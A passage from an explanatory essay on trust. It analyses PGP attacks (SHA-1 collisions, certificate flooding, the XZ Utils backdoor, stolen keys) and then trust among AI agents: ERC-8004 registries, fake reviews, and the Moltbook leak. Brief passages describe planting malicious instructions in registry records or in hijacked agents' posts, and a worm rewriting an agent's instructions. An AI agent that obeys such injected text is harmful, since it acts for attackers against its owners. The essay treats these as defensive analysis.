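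H(P ‖ M) = H(P′ ‖ M′),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one text follows the other. David, a careful introducer, checks Charlie's passport and signs Charlie's key. Charlie copies the signature to the key with Alice's name, where it is equally valid.

David has made no mistake, and a second careful introducer wouldn't help. SHA-1 reads a text block by block, so once the two hashes match, they still match after each signer adds the same closing data S to both texts:

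H(P ‖ M ‖ S) = H(P′ ‖ M′ ‖ S).

Charlie can therefore collect three signatures on his own key and move them all with a single collision. Computing the collision took Leurent and Peyrin two months on 900 rented graphics cards and cost 75,000 dollars, although they estimated that 45,000 would be enough without their false starts. They notified the developers of GnuPG. The modern version of GnuPG now rejects SHA-1 signatures, but the older version still made them by default when the paper appeared.

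The cost of the SHA-1 attack also matters for the 64-bit key IDs that some people adopted after Evil32. In *Collision attack against long Key Ids*, Gallagher (2026) rightly told an alarmed user of GnuPG's mailing list that an attacker can make two keys with the same 64-bit ID but gains little, because he controls both. Gallagher also calls it infeasible, for now, to copy the 64-bit ID of someone else's key, which seems too confident. The search would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, and the SHA-1 attack took work equal to about 2^63.5 hashes. At the same rental prices, the hashing alone would cost around 64,000 dollars. That's a lot to pay for a copied ID, but a thief who wants to redirect one large payment might find it worthwhile. Copying a full fingerprint is still far from feasible.

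### Flooded certificates

Anyone could upload a key to PGP's key servers or add a signature to someone else's key, and servers around the world copied one another's entries and never deleted anything. Hansen, who maintains GnuPG's list of frequently asked questions, took part in the discussions behind this rule in the early 1990s. The designers feared that governments would force operators to replace people's keys, and a network that only added data could restore whatever one server lost.

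In the last week of June 2019, an attacker exploited the rule by attaching huge numbers of worthless signatures to the keys of Hansen and Gillmor, two well-known contributors to PGP software. A third key was soon found to be affected. Hansen's key had almost 150,000 signatures. Gillmor (2019), in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, counted about 55,000 on his own key, totaling 17 megabytes. The attack needed no stolen secret, and neither Hansen nor Gillmor describes any heavy computation.

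The signatures made real keys unusable, rather than making false ones valid, because GnuPG slowed almost to a halt whenever it processed them. On Gillmor's computer, checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. Hansen worried most about the keys that Linux systems use to verify updates. If an attacker flooded one of these keys and an administrator refreshed it from a key server, the system could no longer check its updates and would stop installing them.

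Hansen writes that people had known about this weakness for over a decade. Few programmers understood the servers' software, which had grown out of a doctoral project, and nobody felt qualified to overhaul it. Each operator would also have had to install a new version separately. Because the network had no central authority that a government could pressure, nobody could order a repair.

The fixes were made outside the key server network and separated it from the web of trust. According to Koch's *Release GnuPG 2.2.17* (2019), GnuPG began in July to ignore by default all signatures on keys that it receives from key servers. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, distributes no third-party signatures and shows an owner's name and email address only after the owner has confirmed the address. The old network's main public pool closed in 2021, after people used European privacy law to demand deletions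 that it couldn't carry out.

This stopped the flooding, but the rule now has far fewer signatures to count. David can still sign Alice's key, but a stranger who downloads it from the new server won't see his signature. Alice has to send the signed key herself or publish it elsewhere. A server could perhaps have let owners approve each signature before it appeared, which would prevent floods and still let people vouch for one another. For most users, looking up a key under its owner's email domain has replaced the web of trust, and that requires trusting whoever controls the domain.

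### Two years as a helpful volunteer

XZ Utils is a set of free compression programs that most Linux systems include. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. He had little time and had written about his mental health problems. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and then to publish releases.

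Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. On some Linux systems, the remote login program indirectly loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular secret key run any command on those systems without logging in.

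Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but almost none of the stable ones that companies use. Distributors went back to older versions, and Collin removed the malicious code.

PGP's rules worked as designed in this attack. Jia Tan signed releases with a PGP key that belonged to the Jia Tan account, and the project had given that account permission to publish them, so signature checks gave the correct result. The attack succeeded because people trusted the maintainer after more than two years of good work, and PGP was not designed to measure that kind of trust. Better identity checks might have discouraged the attacker, but a person with a real passport could have done the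 same thing.

The accounts that pressured Collin look like a small Sybil attack. They had little other history, and investigators suspect that they belonged to the same operation, though nobody has proved it. A few accounts were enough because they only had to persuade him. In SybilGuard's terms, the attacker spent two years on one attack edge that led to a large share of the world's servers. Limiting the number of false identities doesn't limit the damage that one of them can do.

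A project can guard against this by requiring a second maintainer to approve each release, and distributors can build programs from the public repository instead of a package that one person prepared. In this case, comparing the package with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but not the disguised test files. Both measures take time from volunteers, who were already short of it.

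### Stolen keys and late revocation

An attacker can avoid the slow work of earning trust by stealing a key that people already trust. In 2008, an intruder in Red Hat's systems managed to get a small number of altered packages of OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, signed with the company's key. Red Hat said that its normal update service hadn't distributed them, and published a tool for finding them. In 2017, Adobe's security team accidentally published its private PGP key on its own website. A password still protected the key, and Adobe replaced it quickly after a researcher noticed.

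Suppose a thief copies the bank's key, the bank notices after 10 days, and the pump company checks for withdrawn keys once a week. The company will accept the thief's signatures for 10 to 17 days. Daily checks would cut the maximum to 11 days, and reducing it much further would require detecting the theft sooner.

A thief who has the main secret key can postpone its expiry date, because the date is set with a signature from the key itself. Careful owners therefore keep the main key on a device that is never online and use subkeys signed by the main key for everyday mail and documents. A thief who steals a subkey can forge messages until the owner revokes it, but he can't vouch for other people's keys or change the expiry date.

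The 2019 flooding also made revocation less reliable. GnuPG usually couldn't import Gillmor's flooded key, so it would have missed a notice withdrawing it. A thief could have exploited this by flooding the owner's key as soon as he stole it. The newer key server passes on revocations even for keys whose owners haven't confirmed an address, but when the server opened, GnuPG couldn't handle keys that arrived without a name. Gillmor had written a fix for Debian's experimental version.

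Because a thief can backdate signatures, the OpenPGP standard treats every signature by a stolen key as suspect, whatever its date. That includes the signatures the introducer made honestly, so the people she vouched for have to find someone else to vouch for them. If she had signed hundreds of keys, the theft of her key could disconnect many honest members at once.

### Cryptographic, social and operational failures

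| Attack | Kind of failure | Could a false key become valid under PGP's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Many false identities | Social: honest people link to them | Only if the user marks enough of them, or of the people they deceive, as introducers |
| Krafft's card | Social: signers didn't look closely | Yes, though his own key was genuine |
| Copied key IDs | Operational: people and programs used eight digits as a name | No, but many users never applied the rule |
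| SHA-1 collision | Cryptographic | Yes, even with careful introducers |
| Flooded certificates | Operational: anyone could add data and nobody could delete it | No, but genuine keys became unusable |
| XZ Utils | Social: a trusted maintainer was hostile | No false key was needed |
| Stolen keys | Operational: poor storage and slow notices | Yes, if the thief takes an introducer's main key |

Software bugs are a separate operational problem. They can make a program report a bad signature as good even when the signature method is sound, though a developer can usually fix them with an update. *Thoughts on To Sign or Not to Sign* (Walfield, 2026) discusses a conference talk that presented 14 flaws in GnuPG and three similar tools, including memory errors and poor checks on input. Walfield disputes the severity of the one in his own project, Sequoia.

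The SHA-1 attack was the most expensive of the attacks whose cost is known. Once GnuPG's developers knew about it, they were able to stop it in their current version by rejecting one kind of signature. There was no comparable fix for tired signers or an overworked maintainer.

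## Registries, endorsements and reputation among AI agents

Software doesn't tire as a person checking passports does, so an agent can check every signature it receives and look up a key's status each time it uses the key. Getting evidence worth checking is harder, because a PGP signature was never meant to show that a key's owner does good work. Suppose the search firm in the bearing purchase goes out of business. The purchasing assistant must then choose a new supplier-search agent from hundreds that advertise the service, none of which it has dealt with before.

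### Six grounds for trusting a stranger

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six kinds of evidence or protection that the assistant could rely on. Hu and Rong reasoned from protocol designs and earlier research and did not test their conclusions with experiments.

The easiest evidence to provide is an agent's description of itself, such as its Agent Card. Without such descriptions the assistant would have nothing to search, and only the operator knows whether the agent has capacity for a job today. But a fraudster can publish the same description as an honest firm, and a signature on the card shows only who published it.

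Signed statements from third parties are harder to fake. A trade association could certify that the search firm is a registered business with insurance, and no cleverly worded prompt can produce the association's signature. But the certificate is only as reliable as the association's checks, and it describes the firm as it was on the day of the check. Readers may also assume a certificate covers more than it does, for example by treating one for handling medical records as evidence that an agent can find bearings.

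With cryptographic proof, the assistant doesn't have to know anything about the other agent's past. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, can sign a statement that it ran a particular program. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed a rule without revealing the data. Both take substantial resources and need a precisely specified task. They also verify only what happened inside the computer. The search agent could prove that it copied an account number faithfully from a website even if the number was the attacker's.

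An agent's operator can also put down a deposit that it loses if the agent cheats. This works for a newcomer with no history, provided that somebody can establish the fraud afterwards. If S is the deposit, q the chance that a fraud leads to its loss and G the gain from the fraud, the deposit deters a calculating cheat only when

q × S > G.

If seven in ten frauds lead to the loss of the deposit, the deposit has to exceed 6,000 euros to protect a payment of 4,200. The same deposit may cover many customers at once, so an agent that cheats ten companies in one afternoon takes 42,000 euros and forfeits 6,000. Hu and Rong add that large deposits favour rich operators and do not deter an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

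Reputation draws on the experience of earlier customers. It can cover qualities that nobody can prove or certify, such as how often an agent's offers are out of date. But it lags behind the agent's behaviour. A fraudster can serve hundreds of small customers honestly and then cheat on a large order, which Hu and Rong call reputation milking. A new agent has no reputation unless fake customers give it one.

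The remaining approach is to limit what the agent can do, so that its honesty matters less. If the new search agent is never given the company's price limit, it can't leak that figure, whatever its operator intends. Such limits don't prevent harm done within them, as with the 4,200-euro payment to a false account.

Hu and Rong recommend combining all six methods, with proofs and deposits for actions that could do serious harm and reputation only for ranking candidates. For a company buying bearings, this probably relies too much on proofs, because cryptography can't show that a supplier exists or that its goods will arrive. A certificate from someone who has visited the supplier, together with a low limit on the first order, would protect the company better.

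### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, combines several of these grounds in one working design. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single party can rewrite. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* as an extension of A2A, which in their view assumes that the two agents already trust each other. The first registries went live on 29 January 2026.

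The identity registry gives each agent a number and records which ledger account owns it. Anyone can register an agent by paying the ledger's transaction fee. The entry links to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses, which may include its Agent Card. The entry also names an account for payments, which the owner can change only with a signature from the new account. This implies that whoever holds the owner's key controls the entry. According to a draft of the standard that Ethereum published, the registry can't guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

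The entry also doesn't show that the agent belongs to the firm it names. The first draft left readers to check this, and a developer in the forum discussion *ERC-8004* pointed out that a stranger could register a firm's web domain before the firm did. OneKey (2026) describes a later, optional check in which the operator places a file on the domain. If the assistant finds the file there, whoever runs the domain has confirmed the link.

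Another contributor to *ERC-8004* considers malicious instructions in ledger records worse than those on ordinary websites, because nobody can remove them. Even if the records are permanent, developers can still keep the registry's free text out of a model's prompt, as they can with Agent Cards.

The reputation registry holds reviews. Each has a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with details such as a proof of payment. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain that any account except the agent's owner and authorised operators can review an agent, even without having used it. Withdrawing a review marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it, and anyone can reply to a review.

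The drafts were stricter than the contracts that went live. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to review it. Ethereum's later draft required a signed authorisation and a score from 0 to 100, but the live contracts require neither. Requiring authorisation would have stopped a competitor from attacking an agent with reviews unless it first became a client. However, a fraudster could still have authorised fake clients of his own, and each agent would have had some control over who could review it.

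The validation registry is for independent checks. An agent's owner asks a validator to examine a piece of work. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a zero-knowledge proof, and then records a verdict. Under Ethereum's draft, the owner's request names the validator, so the verdict means little to a reader who doesn't know that validator. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026. The design in use therefore lacked the proofs and deposits that Hu and Rong rely on for serious actions, leaving only self-description and reputation.

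### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum and two cheaper ledgers, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
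| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a task or payment | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7% of all registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract describes these services as live, but the detailed definition requires only that the file declare one, so the share of working agents may be lower. Mass registration isn't always a sign of fraud. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and passed nearly all of them on to other accounts.

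QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) is typical of reviews that offer no evidence. It gives an agent 80 points and predicts that the way "they've standardized agent interactions" will change the industry. It names no task or payment, and nothing in it would help a company decide whether to hire the agent.

The numbers are also hard to compare. Some reviewers using the label "review" on Ethereum scored agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible. On Base, hundreds of reviews recorded an agent's revenue in the same field.

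A reader who takes a plain average is easy to deceive. If an agent has n reviews with a mean of m, one new review with the value

x = (n + 1) × t − n × m

moves the mean to any target t. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Limiting reviews to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still post many perfect scores. He would need

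k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

of them, rounded up. To raise an agent with 200 reviews from an average of 80 to 90, he would have to post 200 more, which would cost about 54 cents on Base. Most agents had far fewer reviews. On all three ledgers, the median agent needed only one perfect score to reach 90.

The researchers looked for false reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer and grouping reviewers whose money came from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, because strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange may also have one. The proportions in the table could therefore be too high. The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence of fraud, because they worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels.

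Someone was probably filling the registries automatically, and much of this doesn't look like bought praise. Among agents that still had some reviews after the removal, the flagged reviews had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. The study doesn't show that anybody sold reviews or lost money because of them. Little money was at stake, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could attribute to it.

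They conclude that the registry, as deployed, can't serve as a trust signal. That's true for a reader who averages everybody's reviews, which the standard advises against. Its averaging function requires a list of reviewers to count, much as each PGP user picks her own introducers. A thousand fake reviewers have no effect on the average unless somebody lists them. But a careful reader still has few useful reviews to choose from.

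The researchers recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting each reviewer's influence (one had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times) and tying every review to a payment or task. But an attacker can pay his own agent and get the money back, so a proof of payment might cost him only the transaction fees. CryptoSlate also objects that big spenders would look more trustworthy than everyone else.

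### Endorsements with levels and limits

Another draft standard published by Ethereum applies PGP's trust levels to agents. One agent can mark another as unknown, marginally trusted or fully trusted within a stated scope, and software then checks chains of endorsements between strangers. A fourth level marks a withdrawn endorsement. Anyone who consults the registry will see the withdrawal, whereas a PGP user had to wait for a notice to reach her. However, PGP kept its marks private. If the agents' marks are public, an attacker can see which introducers the pump company trusts and focus on deceiving them, which is easier if they all run the same model.

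Trust levels also do not specify how much money to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a public score sets no limit on the loss if a buyer's agent turns it directly into a payment decision. It proposes instead a trust network in which participants extend limited capacity to one another. Suppose the pump company will risk 2,000 euros on its haulier's judgement, and the haulier will risk 500 on a new search firm. That route can then carry at most 500 euros, even if the search firm is a front for a thousand false identities. Advogato's metric used the same idea to limit the number of bad accounts.

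Hu and Rong also scale precautions to the possible loss. In their scheme, a public lookup requires little more than a self-description, a small reversible payment requires a signed request and a small deposit, and a large payment requires much stronger evidence, whatever the agent's reputation.

### What the Moltbook leak did to names and karma

All these methods assume that an agent's messages and reviews come from that agent. For a time in early 2026, that wasn't true on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment, vote and earn a score called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the site's entire database open to the public. The site's web pages contained a key to the database. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, as long as the site also sets rules for which records a visitor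 may see, but Moltbook had set none. Its founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the code.

Anyone could therefore read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents without logging in, along with 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of these messages contained keys to OpenAI's services. With an agent's token, an outsider could post and send messages as that agent. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of an attacker using a popular agent to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency.

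An outsider could change an agent's existing posts without a token. Wiz could still edit a live post after Moltbook's first repair had blocked access to the tokens. An attacker could have put instructions into a well-known agent's posts for thousands of other agents to read. An OpenClaw agent that judged a post by its author's name would have had no way to notice the change.

While the database was open, readers couldn't tell from the name on a post who had written it, and karma was no more reliable. The table of votes was among those Moltbook later had to secure. Anyone could also use a script to register unlimited agents and presumably have them vote for one another. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. One leading agent had 502,223 karma and 18 followers, which is suspicious but doesn't prove manipulation.

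Wiz concludes that Moltbook was largely humans operating fleets of bots. The number of owners doesn't quite show this, since one person can own 88 agents that write their own posts. But Moltbook had no way to tell such an agent from a person posting with a script.

Moltbook secured its database within about three hours of Wiz's first message, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a post made with a stolen token looks like any other. Securing the database doesn't cancel a token that somebody has already copied. Wiz's timeline lists four repairs to the database but doesn't mention replacing the agents' tokens.

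### When the agent changes and its key doesn't

A PGP key usually belongs to one person, but an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent under the same key. If an attacker takes over one copy, its messages carry the reputation of all the others. Giving each copy its own key limits the damage but leaves every new copy without a reputation. An operator can also abandon an identity with a bad record and register a new one. Customers can discourage this by treating newcomers no better than known cheats, but that also penalizes honest newcomers.

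An agent can also change suddenly while keeping the same key. The operator might install a new model, or a worm might rewrite the agent's standing instructions, as one did in Zhang and colleagues' tests on OpenClaw. The owner might also sell the agent. ERC-8004 makes this easy because each identity is a transferable token that keeps its reviews, so a fraudster can buy an identity with a good reputation.

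Suppose the fraudster buys an agent with 1,000 reviews averaging 95 and then cheats every customer. Even if each victim immediately posts a zero, the average stays above 90 until the 56th. At 4,200 euros per order, he will have taken 235,200 euros by then. An average of the last 20 reviews would fall below 90 after only two victims. But he could fill those 20 places with false reviews for about five cents on Base, so a reader who favours recent reviews has to be stricter about who wrote them.

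Hu and Rong recommend reassessing an agent after a security incident or a change of model or owner, and checking it more closely for a while afterward. The ledger records every transfer of ownership and clears the payment account, but it won't necessarily show a change of model. A contributor to *ERC-8004* notes that a published hash can show what text went into an agent's model, but that showing which model processed it takes secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. The registration file can also change without notice if it's on an ordinary website, because the ledger stores only the link.

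Agents have an advantage over PGP users in handling revocation because they can check a credential's status before every payment, or accept only credentials that expire within an hour. Neither measure helps until the owner notices a takeover, because the attacker can keep renewing the credential with the agent's valid key.

Separate keys make it easier to recover from a stolen key. Ethernal, a software vendor, explains that an ERC-8004 agent can sign its daily transactions with one key while the owner keeps the identity token under another, offline. If a thief steals the working key, the owner can replace it without losing the identity or its history, much as with a PGP subkey. Separate keys don't help when an agent has its proper key but follows someone else's instructions.

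### Central, federated and open registries

There is no agreement on who should keep the lists of agents. A central registry is the simplest way to deal with a bad agent, because one operator checks applicants and can shut an agent out everywhere at once. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA, a formally analysed design with a central provider, as strong within one administrative domain. Across companies, SAGA needs a provider that everyone trusts. A central operator's mistake can also expose every agent, as Moltbook's did.

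In a federated arrangement, several registries share a format but each decides which agents to admit. A contributor to *ERC-8004* argued for federation, saying that a single registry would force all agents to find one another in the same way, whereas A2A's documents already allow many registries. Signed credentials suit this approach because an agent can present the same credential to every registry, and each reader decides which issuers to accept.

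Naming services deal with the narrower problem of finding the right address. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites the Agent Name Service, a 2025 proposal for a universal directory of agents modelled on the internet's domain name system. It uses certificates to show which key belongs to which name. The certificates would help against a look-alike Agent Card, but a dishonest agent can still have a valid name.

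Federation's weakness is that an agent expelled from one registry can apply to another. Reputations, good or bad, may also not carry over between registries. Xiong and colleagues compared agents registered on more than one ledger and found no significant correlation between their scores across ledgers.

Supporters of open registries reply that on a public ledger, nobody can shut out a competitor or quietly delete a bad review, and anyone can calculate scores from the same data. But somebody has to filter that data, and CryptoSlate notes that whoever runs the best filters could become a new gatekeeper. One service, Helixa, already ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. A customer who relies on that score has to trust Helixa much as she would a central registry, though she can switch to another service without the agents having to register again.

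According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), most work on such ledgers still consists of local protocols, proposed designs and isolated prototypes, so the dispute depends more on argument than on experience. The pump company doesn't have to take a side, because its assistant could search an open registry and consider only candidates that the trade association has certified. An honest newcomer without a certificate would then get no orders, which is the same problem new PGP users had.
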